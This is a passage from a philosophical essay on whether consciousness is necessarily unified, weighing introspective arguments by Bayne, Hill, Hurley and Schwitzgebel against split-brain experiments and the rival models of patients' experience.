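The contrast between the GPS and the radio also has a simpler explanation. A GPS voice tells the driver when to turn, so activity in the listening network should help to predict activity in the driving network. It shouldn't when the driver is listening to news about something else. The measure may therefore show only that the contents were unrelated, and unrelated contents can still belong to one experience. Defenders of the axiom say this about someone who watches a sunset while thinking about democracy. If they are right, it could also be true of someone who watches the road while listening to the news.

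### Several relations instead of one

The philosopher Christopher Hill questions the unity of consciousness without relying on experiments. He thinks that several relations hold experience together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two of his examples. Experiences have *spatial unity* when they present things as being in the same space, as when Mary feels the wheel and sees the protesters in front of her. They have *attentional unity* when they compete for attention, as when listening closely to the song makes her less attentive to the street. Her thought that it is a good day isn't about anything in the space around her, but it can still distract her from the road.

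On Hill's view, these relations are specific forms of phenomenal unity, much as scarlet and crimson are specific forms of red. If one basic relation joined all of Mary's experiences, a defender of the unity thesis might be able to show with a single argument that it could never fail. With several relations, the defender has to show that any two of her experiences must stand in at least one of them, and it isn't obvious why they must. A thought about mathematics and a faint hum might share no space, and might take so little attention that they didn't compete for it.

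But the comparison with colour also helps the defender. Scarlet and crimson share a feature, since both are red. If spatial and attentional unity are both forms of phenomenal unity, they too share a feature, presumably that there is something it is like to have the two experiences together. Bayne and Chalmers need only this shared feature for their thesis. They can agree with Hill that phenomenal unity comes in several forms and still hold that all of a subject's experiences at a time must be phenomenally unified.

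Hill and Bayne disagree more directly about introspection. Hill reports that however hard he tries, he can't find an experience that includes all the others he is having. Bayne replies that we can find one. The encyclopedia mentions a related worry, that an experience is the particular experience it is partly because of its object. The object of Mary's hearing is the song, and the object of her feeling is the wheel. An experience that included all her others would seem to need an object that included all of theirs, and it is hard to say what that could be. The whole scene at the traffic light would cover the song and the wheel, but not her thought about the day.

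Hill may be looking for the wrong thing. A total experience wouldn't be one more item alongside the song and the warmth, so someone who went through their experiences one by one could miss it. Failing to find it also isn't the same as finding experiences that aren't unified, since he might find that each pair he compares is unified and still never come across an experience that includes them all.

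But Bayne can't dismiss Hill's report as easily as this suggests, because Bayne's argument for unity generalises from a report of the same kind. Hill finds no all-embracing experience in his own case, and he has as much right to generalise from that as Bayne has to generalise from his.

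## Whether introspection could detect disunity

Hill reports that when he introspects, he can't find an experience that includes all his others, while Bayne reports that he can. Either report is evidence of whether consciousness is unified only if people with unified experience would tend to give different reports from people with divided experience.

The divided Mary sees the street and hears the song in one experience and feels the warm wheel in another. If she asks herself whether everything she is experiencing belongs together, and only what she sees and hears affects her answer, she will find the song together with the street. She won't notice that the warmth is separate, because noticing that would take a state that covered all three. At most, her hands will seem numb. But a driver with unified experience and numb hands would notice the same thing, so numbness isn't a sign of division.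 Mary will therefore sincerely but wrongly report that her experience is unified.

This case assumes that her introspection misses some of her experience altogether, which Bayne thinks we have no reason to believe.

### Experiences that introspection can't reach

In *Motivating the Unity Thesis*, Bayne calls an experience *deeply inaccessible* if it occurs in a part of the mind not connected to the mechanisms of introspection. Such experiences might occur inside the mind's modules, specialised systems that do a job such as recognising faces without sharing their workings with the rest of the mind. An experience is *superficially inaccessible* if it is too complex for introspection to take in whole.

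He grants that deeply inaccessible experiences are possible, but sets them aside because we have no evidence of any. He compares them to radical sceptical scenarios, such as the idea that all of life is a dream. They may interest some philosophers, he says, but they shouldn't constrain anyone building a theory.

A lack of evidence counts against something only if we would expect to have found evidence of it. A glance at a lawn can rule out an elephant but might miss a mouse. Nobody could report a deeply inaccessible experience, so we should expect no reports whether or not such experiences occur. The comparison with scepticism doesn't help much either, because a hidden experience in Mary's visual system would leave almost everything she knows untouched, whereas if life is a dream, we know hardly anything about the world. Some theories of consciousness also predict hidden experiences. IIT,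 for example, predicts them in the tiny systems outside the brain's main one. If IIT turned out to be right about that, we would have evidence of experiences that nobody had ever introspected.

Bayne's policy is still reasonable for most research, since scientists can't take account of every experience that might exist undetected. But he uses introspection to support a claim about *all* of a person's experiences. If he assumes that introspection can reach all of them, his claim rests partly on that assumption. He could limit the claim to experiences that a person can introspect, but that would be much weaker than the unity thesis.

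### Twelve characters at a glance

Bayne takes superficially inaccessible experiences more seriously, because Sperling's experiment suggests that people have them. People could report about three of the four characters in whichever row the tone indicated, so about nine of the twelve must still have been available when it sounded, about twice as many as they could report when asked for the whole grid.

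Bayne's preferred explanation is that people see most of the characters in detail, but a bottleneck allows them to report, and perhaps introspect, only a few. He acknowledges other explanations. For example, people might consciously see only that there are a dozen or so characters, and become conscious of the details once the tone draws their attention to a row. In that case, the experiment wouldn't involve any inaccessible experiences.

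Bayne and Chalmers used this experiment to argue that experiences can be unified without being accessible together. Their argument makes it harder to rely on introspection, because it supports Masrour's doubt that people can introspect their whole experience at once.

A critic might say that an experience of the whole grid could be separate from the experiences of its columns. Bayne replies that a mind built like that would have little to recommend it, and that if the contents of experiences ever constrain which experiences are unified, they should do so here. The case of two columns is harder. Suppose someone can introspect their experience of the left column or the right column, but not both together. We might expect unified experiences to be available to introspection together, so this looks like evidence that the two aren't unified.

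Bayne answers that two columns have too much content to get through the bottleneck at once. He also thinks that being able to introspect each column separately is evidence of unity, because experiences that weren't unified would be unlikely to be available to the same systems in the mind. It would count against him if a person couldn't introspect two experiences together even though their combined content was less than that of another experience the person could introspect. The amount of content wouldn't explain the failure, so we would have reason to think that the two experiences were separate. He knows of no such case.

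The bottleneck removes a reason to deny unity, but it doesn't provide a reason to believe in it, because the columns would be too much to introspect together even if they belonged to separate experiences. Bayne's positive case therefore depends on the columns being available to the same systems. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since one system could draw on two experiences that have no connection to each other. Bayne may be right that minds are unlikely to work that way, but then his evidence comes from a view about how minds work rather than from introspection.

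How much this matters depends on how much we experience. Bayne describes his own experience at a typical moment as a small focus, involving at most two or three senses and only a few objects in any detail. Around it is a fringe that may include a mood, a sense of how his body is oriented and some stray thoughts. Some research fits this sparse picture. People can quickly and reliably tell the number of items in front of them only up to about four, and they can identify only about four smells in a mixture. If experience is that sparse, a person may be able to introspect nearly all of it at once. But in that case people probably didn't see most of Sperling's characters in detail, and his experiment is no longer a real example of unity without access. It is therefore hard to use the experiment as such an example and also trust people to survey their whole experience.

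### Whether unity is joint introspectibility

These doubts would be much weaker if being unified just *consisted in* being introspectible together, because anyone who introspected two experiences together would then be right that they were unified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists *introspective unity*, the relation that allows a single act of introspection to cover several experiences, as a distinct sense of unity. Dainton considered and rejected the proposal that phenomenal unity is nothing more than introspective unity. Gilmore (2003) also rejects it in *The Introspectibility Thesis*, but argues that Dainton's reasons don't work.

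The proposal fails if it requires people to *actually* introspect, because Mary can hear the song while seeing the street without thinking about either experience. If it requires only the capacity to introspect, Hill offers raccoons as a counterexample. They seem to have unified sensory fields, but they lack the concepts needed to form beliefs about their own experiences. Dainton suggested to Gilmore that raccoons might be aware of their experiences without using concepts, in a way more like perception. Gilmore replies that there could surely be creatures that lack even this kind of awareness, and guesses that frogs are an example.

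A looser version requires only that someone *could* have introspected the experiences together in some possible situation, for example if surgery had improved the raccoon's brain. Dainton argues that even this is too strict. Attending to a slight headache usually makes it worse, and a worse pain is a different pain. So nobody could have introspected the original headache, although it was unified with everything else the person was experiencing. Gilmore points out that this doesn't follow. Dainton would have had a different pain if he had attended to his headache that day, but on a less stressful day he might have had a milder headache, which his attention would have intensified into exactly the pain he actually had.

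Gilmore's own counterexample uses a device that the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined, which lets a person disconnect and reconnect the two halves of their brain at will. While the halves are disconnected, one supports a visual experience, the other supports an auditory experience, and nothing joins them. Yet the person could have introspected the two together, because they could have left the halves connected. So the mere possibility of joint introspection isn't enough for unity. (This assumes that the very same experiences could have occurred in a connected brain, which some holists would deny.)

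The example doesn't affect the version about capacities, because the person can't introspect both experiences while the halves are disconnected. Being able to introspect two experiences together at a given moment may therefore be enough for unity, even if raccoons show that it isn't necessary. That would help Bayne somewhat. If Mary introspects the song and the warmth together, they are together at that time, but she still needs a reason to think they were together before she looked.

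### The refrigerator light again

Bayne answered the refrigerator light problem by saying that we know why opening the door turns on the light, but know nothing similar about introspection. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Disunity of Consciousness in Everyday Experience*, suggests how introspection might create the unity it seems to find. Someone driving a familiar route while thinking about philosophy sees the road, feels the wheel and has conscious thoughts that have little to do with either. If the driver asks whether all these experiences are together, the question may produce a thought of the form "I am conscious of this together with that", and that thought might be what joins them.

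Brentano's argument about comparison makes this more plausible. If comparing two experiences takes a single state that covers both, then asking whether they are together requires bringing them together, and the answer will tend to be yes whether or not they were together before. In reply to a reader's question, Schwitzgebel says that introspection might really bring experiences together. He doesn't think the unity would then be an illusion, and says the only mistake would be to conclude that the experiences were together beforehand.

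Introspection seems to change some of what it examines, as Dainton's headache suggests. In *Introspection, What?*, Schwitzgebel (2011) describes noticing a song in his head that seemed to become sharper as he reflected on it. When he tried to identify an emotion, he suspected that a vague tension had turned into anxiety about a deadline partly because he had considered that explanation. These examples supply a little of the background knowledge that Bayne thought was missing. But none of them shows introspection joining two separate experiences, which is very different from making a pain worse or a tune sharper. One of Schwitzgebel's readers, Marco Masi, proposes the reverse, that experience is always unified and introspection breaks it up. That would explain why Hill can't find a total experience.

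Bayne also suspects that older mechanisms for perceiving the body and its surroundings already unify experience. Schwitzgebel accepts that the senses sometimes work closely together. In the McGurk effect, for example, watching a speaker's lips can change which syllable a listener hears. But people may also constantly experience their feet in their shoes, background noise, hunger, moods and inner speech. Schwitzgebel thinks we have no good evidence of a process that always unifies all of these experiences.

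Some theories of consciousness could provide such a process. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many other processes can use. This would explain unity if the workspace also combined its contents into a single representation, but Schwitzgebel sees no clear reason to think it does. He thinks that, on balance, the way the mind is organised counts against unity. This conclusion also needs an extra premise, because even if two processes hardly affect each other, there might still be something it is like to have the resulting experiences together. Watching a sunset while thinking about democracy may be an example.

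Mary could try to avoid the problem by remembering the moment before she looked inward. But people who decide to check their experience are usually reflecting on it already, so the previous moment isn't typical. Memories from several minutes earlier may be incomplete or distorted by people's own theories. Schwitzgebel's best suggestion is to carry a beeper that goes off at random and, as planned in advance, judge the moment just before the beep. But even then, remembering three experiences together doesn't show that they occurred together, just as finding three balls together in your hand doesn't show that they were together a moment ago. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel suggests that memory, like introspection, may impose unity where there was none.

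Schwitzgebel tried catching himself off guard in this way a few times over a week and found the judgement difficult. He tentatively recalled "strands of this and that", at best loosely joined. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one person who had just thought of an argument for disunity, but it suggests that the answer is not obvious from memory. In an essay that another of Schwitzgebel's readers quotes, Susan Blackmore reports a similar uncertainty about consciousness itself. She has her students ask themselves, as often as they can each day, whether they are conscious now. They often say that they always seem to be conscious when they ask, but become less sure that they were conscious a moment before.

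### Not noticing a division

People who close one eye don't see a hole in the scene in front of them, although the open eye has a blind spot where it detects no light. They may think they have noticed that the scene has no gaps, when they have only failed to notice one. People could make a similar mistake about their experience, and take the lack of any feeling of division for a feeling of unity.

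Bayne would answer that people are aware of their experiences *as* unified, which is more than not noticing a division. He has a point about the experiences people actually find together, since Mary does experience the song with the warmth when she attends to both. But her unity judgement is about all her experiences, and her only basis for moving from "these are together" to "these are all I have" is that she finds no others.

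Hurley (1994), in *Unity and Objectivity*, argues that even a positive feeling of unity wouldn't settle whether consciousness is unified. She builds on Bernard Williams's reply to Georg Lichtenberg, who had objected that Descartes was entitled to say only that thinking was going on, not "I think". If we know only that there is a thought about a song and a thought about warmth, we don't know whether anyone is thinking about both. It doesn't help that the thoughts are consistent, because different people can have consistent thoughts. Adding "I" to each thought doesn't help either, because one person could think "*I* am hearing a song" and another "*I* am feeling warmth". Nor does adding a name, since two people could each believe that they were the one and only Mary. Whatever we add is "just more content", and we can ask again whether this content belongs with the rest.

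The same applies to a feeling of unity. If part of what Mary experiences is that everything is together, two separate streams could each include that feeling. Hurley concludes that something outside the contents of consciousness must determine which experiences are together. She leaves open what it is, but it could be a fact about persons or about the brain.

She also considers what she calls a naive objection, that we don't need a general principle because we can just check whether there is an experience of the song and the warmth together. She replies that introspection may reveal what *type* of experience is occurring, but not which particular experience it is. Two people can have exactly similar experiences of a song without sharing an experience. If one person had two exactly similar experiences of the song in separate streams, nothing in either stream would show that there were two.

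Bayne illustrates the worry with two imaginary people. One has a single stream of consciousness, and the other has two streams with exactly the same contents as the first person's stream. Both would say that their experience was unified, but only the first would be right. Bayne declines to reply that the second person is impossible because experience is necessarily unified, since he would be assuming the thesis he wants introspection to support.

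Bayne instead appeals to his rule for counting experiences, which Mendelovici criticises and which doesn't allow one person to have two exactly similar experiences at once. He adds that such duplicates would threaten introspection only if they were common. Roland Puccetti and Joseph Bogen thought they were common, partly because the two halves of an ordinary brain process the same kinds of stimuli. Bayne answers that we don't know how much of the processing behind experience occurs in both halves, and that matching areas may work together to produce one experience. This makes widespread duplication look unlikely, but the evidence again comes from the brain, not from introspection.

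Bayne also claims that Hurley's worry depends on exact duplicates. Suppose that one of Mary's streams contained the street and the song, and the other contained the street and the warmth. He thinks she would then have an introspective reason to deny that her experience was unified, because no experience of hers would include everything. But to notice this, Mary would need a single act of introspection that covers both streams, and such an act might join them. If each stream has its own acts of introspection, she judges that the street and the song are together, and separately judges that the street and the warmth are together. Nothing seems to be missing in either case. So Hurley's worry also applies to people whose streams differ.

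### How much a report of unity tells us

A divided person might have several reasons to say that their experience was unified. In *Introspection, What?*, Schwitzgebel argues that people base introspective judgements on much more than the experience they are judging. When he looks at a tree, he judges that he is having a greenish visual experience partly because he knows he is looking at something green, and a friend standing beside him could guess that he is having one. Mary knows that she is one person sitting in one car, and she has probably heard people describe consciousness as a stream. This might incline her to report unity whatever her experience was like.

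The strength of a person's report that her mind is unified, as evidence of unity, depends on how often divided minds would report the same thing. Suppose, for illustration, that a mind is initially equally likely to be unified or divided, and that unified minds would report unity 99% of the time. If divided minds would also report unity 99% of the time, her report is no evidence, and the chance that her mind is unified stays at 50%. If divided minds would do so only 50% of the time, the chance rises to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.50), or about 66%. If they would do so only 5% of the time, it rises to about 95%.

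Asking more people may not help. Suppose human minds are either all unified or all divided, and each divided person would independently have a 50% chance of reporting unity. If ten people all reported unity, the chance that human minds are unified would be about 99.9%. But the 50% could instead reflect our ignorance of whether divided people would nearly always notice the division or hardly ever notice it. Ten reports of unity would then almost rule out divisions that people notice, but would be no evidence against divisions that they don't. The chance that human minds are unified would stay at about two thirds, however many people reported unity. Bayne says his argument can draw on everyone who has reflected on their experience and found it unified. If these people's introspection has the same limits, they add much less support than the same number of independent reports would.

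The same numbers also apply to Hill, who reports that he doesn't find unity. If unified minds report unity 99% of the time and divided minds do so 50% of the time, his report lowers the chance that his mind is unified from 50% to about 2%. Hardly anyone would draw that conclusion from one philosopher's report. More likely, some people with unified experience fail to report it, perhaps because of their theories. But if theories can influence Hill's report, they can influence Bayne's too.

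How often a divided mind would report unity depends on how it is divided. If some of the person's experiences are deeply inaccessible, they have no effect on what the person reports, so a divided mind should report unity about as often as a unified one. It could report unity much less often if the person could introspect two separate experiences in a single act without joining them. Reports of unity are good evidence against this second kind of division, at least while people are introspecting.

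## What split-brain patients and other clinical cases show

Split-brain patients are probably the strongest candidates for human beings with a divided consciousness. Surgeons have cut their corpus callosum, the large bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain, to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Most of the operations took place in the 1960s, though surgeons still perform some as a last resort. The patients generally say they feel the same as before. In laboratory experiments, however, they often can't say what they have just seen, even though they can write it down or pick it out with one hand.

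### One word for each hemisphere

The experiments rely on the way the brain's connections cross over. Information about whatever is on one side of the point a person is looking at goes first to the opposite hemisphere, which also has most of the control over the hand on that side. In most people the left hemisphere also controls speech. Split-brain patients can make up for much of what they have lost by moving their eyes, which lets both hemispheres receive information about the same objects. To prevent this, experimenters ask patients to stare at a central point and show them words or pictures for about a tenth of a second, which is too short for an eye movement.

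In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a patient looks at the middle of the word TAXABLE, so that TAX falls on the left and ABLE on the right. The patient says "able" when asked what the word is, but writes "tax" when asked to write it with the left hand. The left hemisphere, which controls speech, received only ABLE, while the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand, received only TAX.

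Lövgren (2025), in *Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain*, discusses a similar experiment that Roger Sperry described in 1974. The patient saw KEY on the left and RING on the right. She said she had seen "ring" and denied seeing any other word. Then, with her left hand hidden from view, she felt for the matching object and chose a key, although a ring and a keyring were also there. When the experimenter asked what she had chosen, she said it was a ring.

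A split-brain patient's drawings can give the false impression that the patient has combined two words shown on opposite sides of the visual field. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, describe a patient, J.W., who saw ARROW on one side and BOW on the other and drew a bow and arrow with his left hand. When the words were HOT and DOG, he drew a fire and then a dog on top of it. He never drew a hot dog. The left hemisphere seems to have enough control over the left hand for each hemisphere to have added its own item to the picture.

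These are failures of access unity. It is a further question whether the patient's experiences of the words are also separate.

### What crosses without a corpus callosum

Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients show few signs of division. Joseph Bogen, an early researcher, remarked on their "social ordinariness" (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020, *Split-Brain*). It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because nobody has systematically observed their daily lives in much detail.

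Emotion also seems to cross between the hemispheres. A patient who sees TAX on the left and ABLE on the right may feel a fear that influences both what she says and what she does with her left hand. The operation leaves the connections beneath the cortex intact, and many researchers think emotional experience depends on regions there. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter doubts this, because other areas also contribute to emotion.

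Some visual information crosses between the hemispheres too. Patients can judge whether two tilted lines on opposite sides of the visual field would meet if extended. They can also tell whether two dots, one on each side, appear in a sequence that looks like a single moving dot. Nearly every patient can detect a flash anywhere in view and report where it was, with either hand or in words. De Haan and colleagues suggest that when patients in the early experiments said they had seen "nothing" on the left, they may have meant that they couldn't identify what they saw.

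Yair Pinto and his colleagues tested two patients, DDC and DDV. *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017) reported that, as expected, the patients couldn't compare pictures on opposite sides of the visual field. But they recognised the location, orientation and identity of things on either side at rates well above chance, and did about equally well whether they answered with the left hand, with the right hand or aloud. This was also true when they were highly confident. The stimuli included dots, simple shapes, tilted rectangles and pictures of objects, and the researchers used an eye-tracker to check that the patients kept looking at the centre.

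Neuroskeptic's *Split Brain, Undivided Consciousness?* reports that both patients also said they saw the whole scene in front of them, controlled their whole body and noticed no other conscious agent in it. Pinto and his colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but doesn't create two conscious perceivers.

### Cues between the hemispheres

Volz and colleagues think the hemispheres could be passing each other cues. A movement of the eyes or face too small for an observer to notice might indicate where something appeared. They rely on a 1971 experiment in which a patient known as L.B. correctly named numbers from 2 to 9 that flashed on his left, but took longer with larger numbers. He explained that he counted silently until one number "stood out". The cue may have been a slight muscle movement or a signal through the deeper parts of the brain. In either case, his correct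 answers didn't show that he had seen the numbers in the ordinary way.

Response times could help reveal this kind of cueing. The patients in the 2017 study took about the same time to point with either hand. Volz and colleagues reply that patients may have become very fast at cueing over the years, and that either hemisphere can guide the arm in simple pointing. Arm control couldn't explain correct spoken answers, but Pinto's team didn't report response times for those.

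The two groups disagree about what the patients could recognise. Volz and colleagues interpret the results as showing that one patient could report an object's location but not its identity when the answer had to come from the opposite hemisphere. They would expect this from cueing, since location is easier to signal than identity. Pinto's team reported that information about identity also crossed between the hemispheres.

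Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) reply in *Visual integration across fixation* that patients have little reason to develop elaborate cues, because eye and head movements keep both hemispheres informed in daily life. They also doubt that cues carry more than about one bit of information, which is enough to choose between two equally likely options but not for most of their tasks.

In their new experiments, two shapes flashed up, and DDC had to say whether they were the same and how confident he was. When both shapes were on one side, he did better than chance. When they were on opposite sides, he was only guessing, yet he was highly confident on 52% of these trials, compared with 21% when both were on one side. He also said that the comparisons across the centre were much easier.

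DDC's confidence in his judgement about the two shapes shows that someone can lose the ability to combine what he sees on the left and right without noticing. The task did not test his judgement about the unity of his consciousness, but the result suggests that his introspective report that his consciousness is unchanged is weak evidence that it is unified.

In the second experiment, DDC saw a square or a circle, followed after a pause by a question mark or an X. He had to name the earlier shape if he saw the question mark and answer "X" if he saw the X. He was right 80.8% of the time when the two items were on opposite sides and 74.2% when they were on the same side. Pinto and colleagues conclude that he can still deliberately combine information across the hemispheres, and that the operation divided only a faster, automatic process.

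These results are less impressive than they look. He could answer correctly on the X trials without remembering the shape. On the question-mark trials alone, his scores fell to 68.7% for opposite sides and 58.7% for the same side. Pinto and colleagues report that both were above chance, but someone who recognises the question mark knows the answer is "square" or "circle" and can guess correctly half the time. With at most 48 trials of each kind, 58.7% could easily be guesswork, although 68.7% probably isn't.

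The deliberate task also needed very little information to cross between the hemispheres. Choosing between a square and a circle, or between a question mark and an X, takes one bit, so even the limited cues that Pinto and colleagues allow could have been enough. They reply that the patient would have noticed himself using such a strategy, and that another patient, with a partly severed corpus callosum, failed a matching task despite a delay. However, L.B. did notice his strategy, and patients may differ in how well they learn one.

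### One centimetre of fibres

In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested four patients who had had the operation more recently. Three (NR, TJ and LJ) had a completely severed corpus callosum, and the fourth, BT, still had about a centimetre of it at the back. According to UC Santa Barbara, BT's surgeon had intended to cut all of it but stopped because an artery was becoming dangerously congested.

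The researchers touched a patient's finger and asked the patient to indicate the same place using either the same hand or the other one. They also asked blindfolded patients to name objects placed in each hand, and showed them fingers to count on each side. These are the numbers of correct answers:

| Task | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate a touch with the same hand | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
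| Locate a touch with the other hand | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
| Name an object in the right hand | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
| Name an object in the left hand | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |
| Count fingers on the right | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | not tested |
| Count fingers on the left | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | not tested |

Bekir and colleagues had expected BT to combine what he saw on the two sides but not what he felt with his two hands, because his surviving fibres are in a part of the corpus callosum that mainly carries visual information. But he showed no sign of disconnection in any task. Brain scans in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2025) also showed that activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated in patients who kept some of these fibres, and that a complete cut severely disrupted this coordination.

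TJ said she felt nothing in her left hand, yet she could accurately locate touches on it with the thumb of the same hand. In another task, she couldn't arrange coloured blocks into simple patterns with her right hand, and said something was wrong with her eyesight. She then made most of the patterns quickly with her left hand. Her explanation about her eyesight resembles what earlier patients said to explain actions that began in the right hemisphere.

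Many of the scores come from very few trials, partly because the researchers stopped when patients became frustrated. NR named three of the five objects in his left hand, and Bekir and colleagues count this as chance performance only because there were too few trials to rule chance out. TJ scored 26 out of 26 when using the same hand and 4 out of 30 when using the other, which is much stronger evidence.

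Bekir and colleagues argue that their results support the classic account against Pinto's. The results show that disconnection is real and can be severe, but not that Pinto's team was wrong about DDC and DDV. The three patients with complete cuts were tested 6 to 34 months after surgery, while DDC and DDV were tested decades after theirs and so had much longer to adapt. BT also had about six years to recover before his first tests, and nobody knows how he would have performed soon after the operation.

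BT's case also shows that we can infer little from the amount of severed tissue alone. Surgeons cut most of his corpus callosum, yet on these tests he is as integrated as a healthy person. Bekir and colleagues suggest that his brain had to keep some minimum number of fibres to reorganise itself. If so, a small difference in surgery could greatly change what a patient can combine. All of these tests measure access, so phenomenal unity may not depend on those fibres in the same way.

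### Two streams

The traditional view is that split-brain patients have two streams of consciousness, one for each hemisphere. This view explains why patients can't combine the words and why the two hands give different answers, and it fits evidence that the hemispheres can do demanding work at the same time. Volz and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment in which patients searched a display for a target about twice as fast when it was split evenly between the two sides as when it was all on one side. People with intact brains were no faster with the split display. In a 1985 experiment, patients remembered two visual sequences at once, one on each side, which healthy people couldn't do.

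Lövgren argues for separate experiences from the patient who saw KEY and RING:

1. She experiences KEY and RING at the same time.
2. These experiences aren't access-unified.
3. If they aren't access-unified, they aren't phenomenally unified.
4. So, if she is one subject, she has experiences that aren't phenomenally unified.

One could object that she processed KEY without experiencing it. People with blindsight, a condition caused by brain damage, can guess correctly about things they say they can't see. Lövgren replies that they don't use this information as the split-brain patient does. A thirsty person with blindsight may be able to say where a glass of water is, but won't reach for it and drink. The split-brain patient understood the word KEY, worked out what a key would feel like and found one by touch. This makes it likely that she experienced the word, but doesn't prove it, because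 unconscious processes might also be able to guide such a search.

Lövgren defends the third step as the best explanation of the patient's behaviour. In 2003, Bayne and Chalmers suggested instead that split-brain patients have unified experience but limited access to it, like the people in Sperling's experiment who saw more letters than they could report. However, a limit on how much gets through can't explain DDC's results, because he could compare two shapes on the same side but not two on opposite sides. His results are close to what Bayne said would count against unity, a failure to introspect two experiences together that the amount of content doesn't explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bayne later gave up the access explanation, partly because a failure of access unity is the strongest behavioural evidence we have of phenomenal disunity.

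Patients' unified behavior in daily life is hardest to explain on the two-stream model. Eye and head movements can show both hemispheres the same kitchen, but two people who see the same kitchen can still want to make different meals. If each stream guides its own decisions, we would expect more conflict than anyone has reported.

De Haan and colleagues propose a way to test whether the two hemispheres make separate decisions. A patient would choose one of four options and signal the choice by imagining something, and researchers would try to read the choice from each hemisphere with a brain scanner. Two independent decision-makers choosing at random would agree about a quarter of the time. If the hemispheres kept disagreeing, it would be hard to believe that a single agent was choosing. Agreement would be harder to interpret, since two decision-makers with the same memories and tastes might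 often choose the same thing.

Those who think split-brain patients have two streams of consciousness also have to explain what the hemispheres share, such as fear. They can say the fear occurs twice, once in each stream. Bayne objects that one subject can't have two exactly similar experiences at once, but his objection relies on the rule for counting experiences that Mendelovici criticised for making unity too easy to defend.

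### One stream that switches sides

Bayne now prefers a *switch model*, in which a patient has a single stream of consciousness that moves between the hemispheres as they compete for attention. On this model, the patient's consciousness depends on her left hemisphere when she says "ring" and on her right when she finds the key. She never has separate experiences of the two words at the same time, so her case is consistent with the unity thesis. The model has some experimental support. When one hemisphere takes control, or is ready to, the patient sometimes seems to lose awareness of what only the other hemisphere has received.

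Bayne considers several explanations of why split-brain patients behave normally in daily life. One hemisphere might be in control most of the time, the switches between hemispheres might be too fast to notice, or a less focused kind of attention might allow one stream of consciousness to extend across both. He admits that it is harder to explain why patients don't notice the conflicts. If a single stream contains first the word RING and then KEY, the patient ought to be puzzled. Bayne compares this failure to notice with cases in which brain damage leaves people unaware of their own disabilities, and DDC's misplaced confidence suggests that split-brain patients can be similarly unaware.

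The search experiment is a more serious problem, because patients could hardly search a divided display twice as fast if only one hemisphere could attend to it at a time. Hill makes the related objection that attending closely to one place usually takes attention away from the area around it on the same side, and has little effect on the other side. Bayne could say that one hemisphere searches unconsciously. But he also thinks that close attention is what makes a hemisphere conscious, so he would have to explain why the attention involved in searching isn't enough.

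Bayne defends the switch model partly because it preserves the unity thesis. This is reasonable for someone who already has good grounds for the thesis. But split-brain cases then can't provide independent support for it, because interpreting them already relies partly on the thesis.

### Two streams only in the laboratory

A third view is that patients have one stream of consciousness in daily life and two during experiments. Hurley, Tye and others have defended versions of it. Downey (2017), in *Split-brain syndrome and extended perceptual consciousness*, calls his version the "experimental aberration model". On this model, patients act as one person in daily life because their consciousness is unified then, and they give conflicting answers in the laboratory because the experiment has divided it.

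The same fibres are missing before, during and after the experiment, so anyone who thinks a split-brain patient's consciousness divides only during the experiment has to say what else changes. Downey and others answer that consciousness can depend on more than the brain. When one hemisphere starts an eye or head movement, the movement changes what both hemispheres receive, and this loop through the body and its surroundings may unify the patient's experience. Staring at a fixed point while words flash by, as the experiment requires, would then break the loop.

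Peter Godfrey-Smith supports this with evidence from other animals. Only placental mammals have large direct connections between the hemispheres. Other mammals have fewer, birds fewer still, and reptiles and fish very few, yet most of these animals behave as single agents. This shows that a body can coordinate two weakly connected hemispheres, but not that coordination makes their experience phenomenally unified, since we know even less about what it is like to be a fish than to be a split-brain patient.

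Bayne and Schechter reply that interactions through the senses and muscles can't join experiences into a single stream. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs constantly respond to each other's movements, but their experiences stay separate. A supporter can say that the hemispheres are much more tightly coupled than the movers, but then needs to explain how tight the coupling has to be to create unity, and why that much would be enough.

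Some philosophers reject these models and think that patients have one partly unified stream of consciousness. A single fear might be unified with the experience of TAX and with the experience of ABLE, although these two experiences aren't unified with each other. If partial unity is coherent, it would explain why only some information crosses between the hemispheres and why the amount varies.

### How many subjects a patient is

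Two streams of consciousness in a split-brain patient would refute the unity thesis only if they belonged to the same subject. Bayne counts subjects by counting animals, so on his view they would belong to the same subject, which is why the switch model matters so much to him.

Schechter accepts that a split-brain patient has two streams of consciousness, and she counts two subjects. In The Brains Blog's *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, she calls the two thinkers R and L, after the hemispheres they depend on. Each has thoughts and intentions that the other can't introspect. L, who does nearly all the talking, uses "I" for everything the patient does. After an action that began in the right hemisphere, L may say "I didn't mean to do that", but never "She did it".

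A critic could take this as evidence that there is only one thinker. Schechter answers that R and L can't tell themselves apart because they share a body. People normally distinguish themselves from others partly by feeling one body from the inside and moving it directly, but R and L both have this relation to the same body. From L's point of view, an action by R is just something that L didn't intend. People who repeatedly quit a drug and relapse have a similar experience, and they wonder what is wrong with them rather than suspecting that someone else is acting. Split-brain patients can also attribute such actions to their seizures and brain surgery.

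Schechter nonetheless holds that R and L together are one person. In her view, a person must be able to see herself as the object of other people's thoughts, an ability that shyness and embarrassment require. R can't feel shy in front of L, just as Schechter can't feel shy in front of her own left hand. R and L live as parts of one person because they can't relate to each other as separate people.

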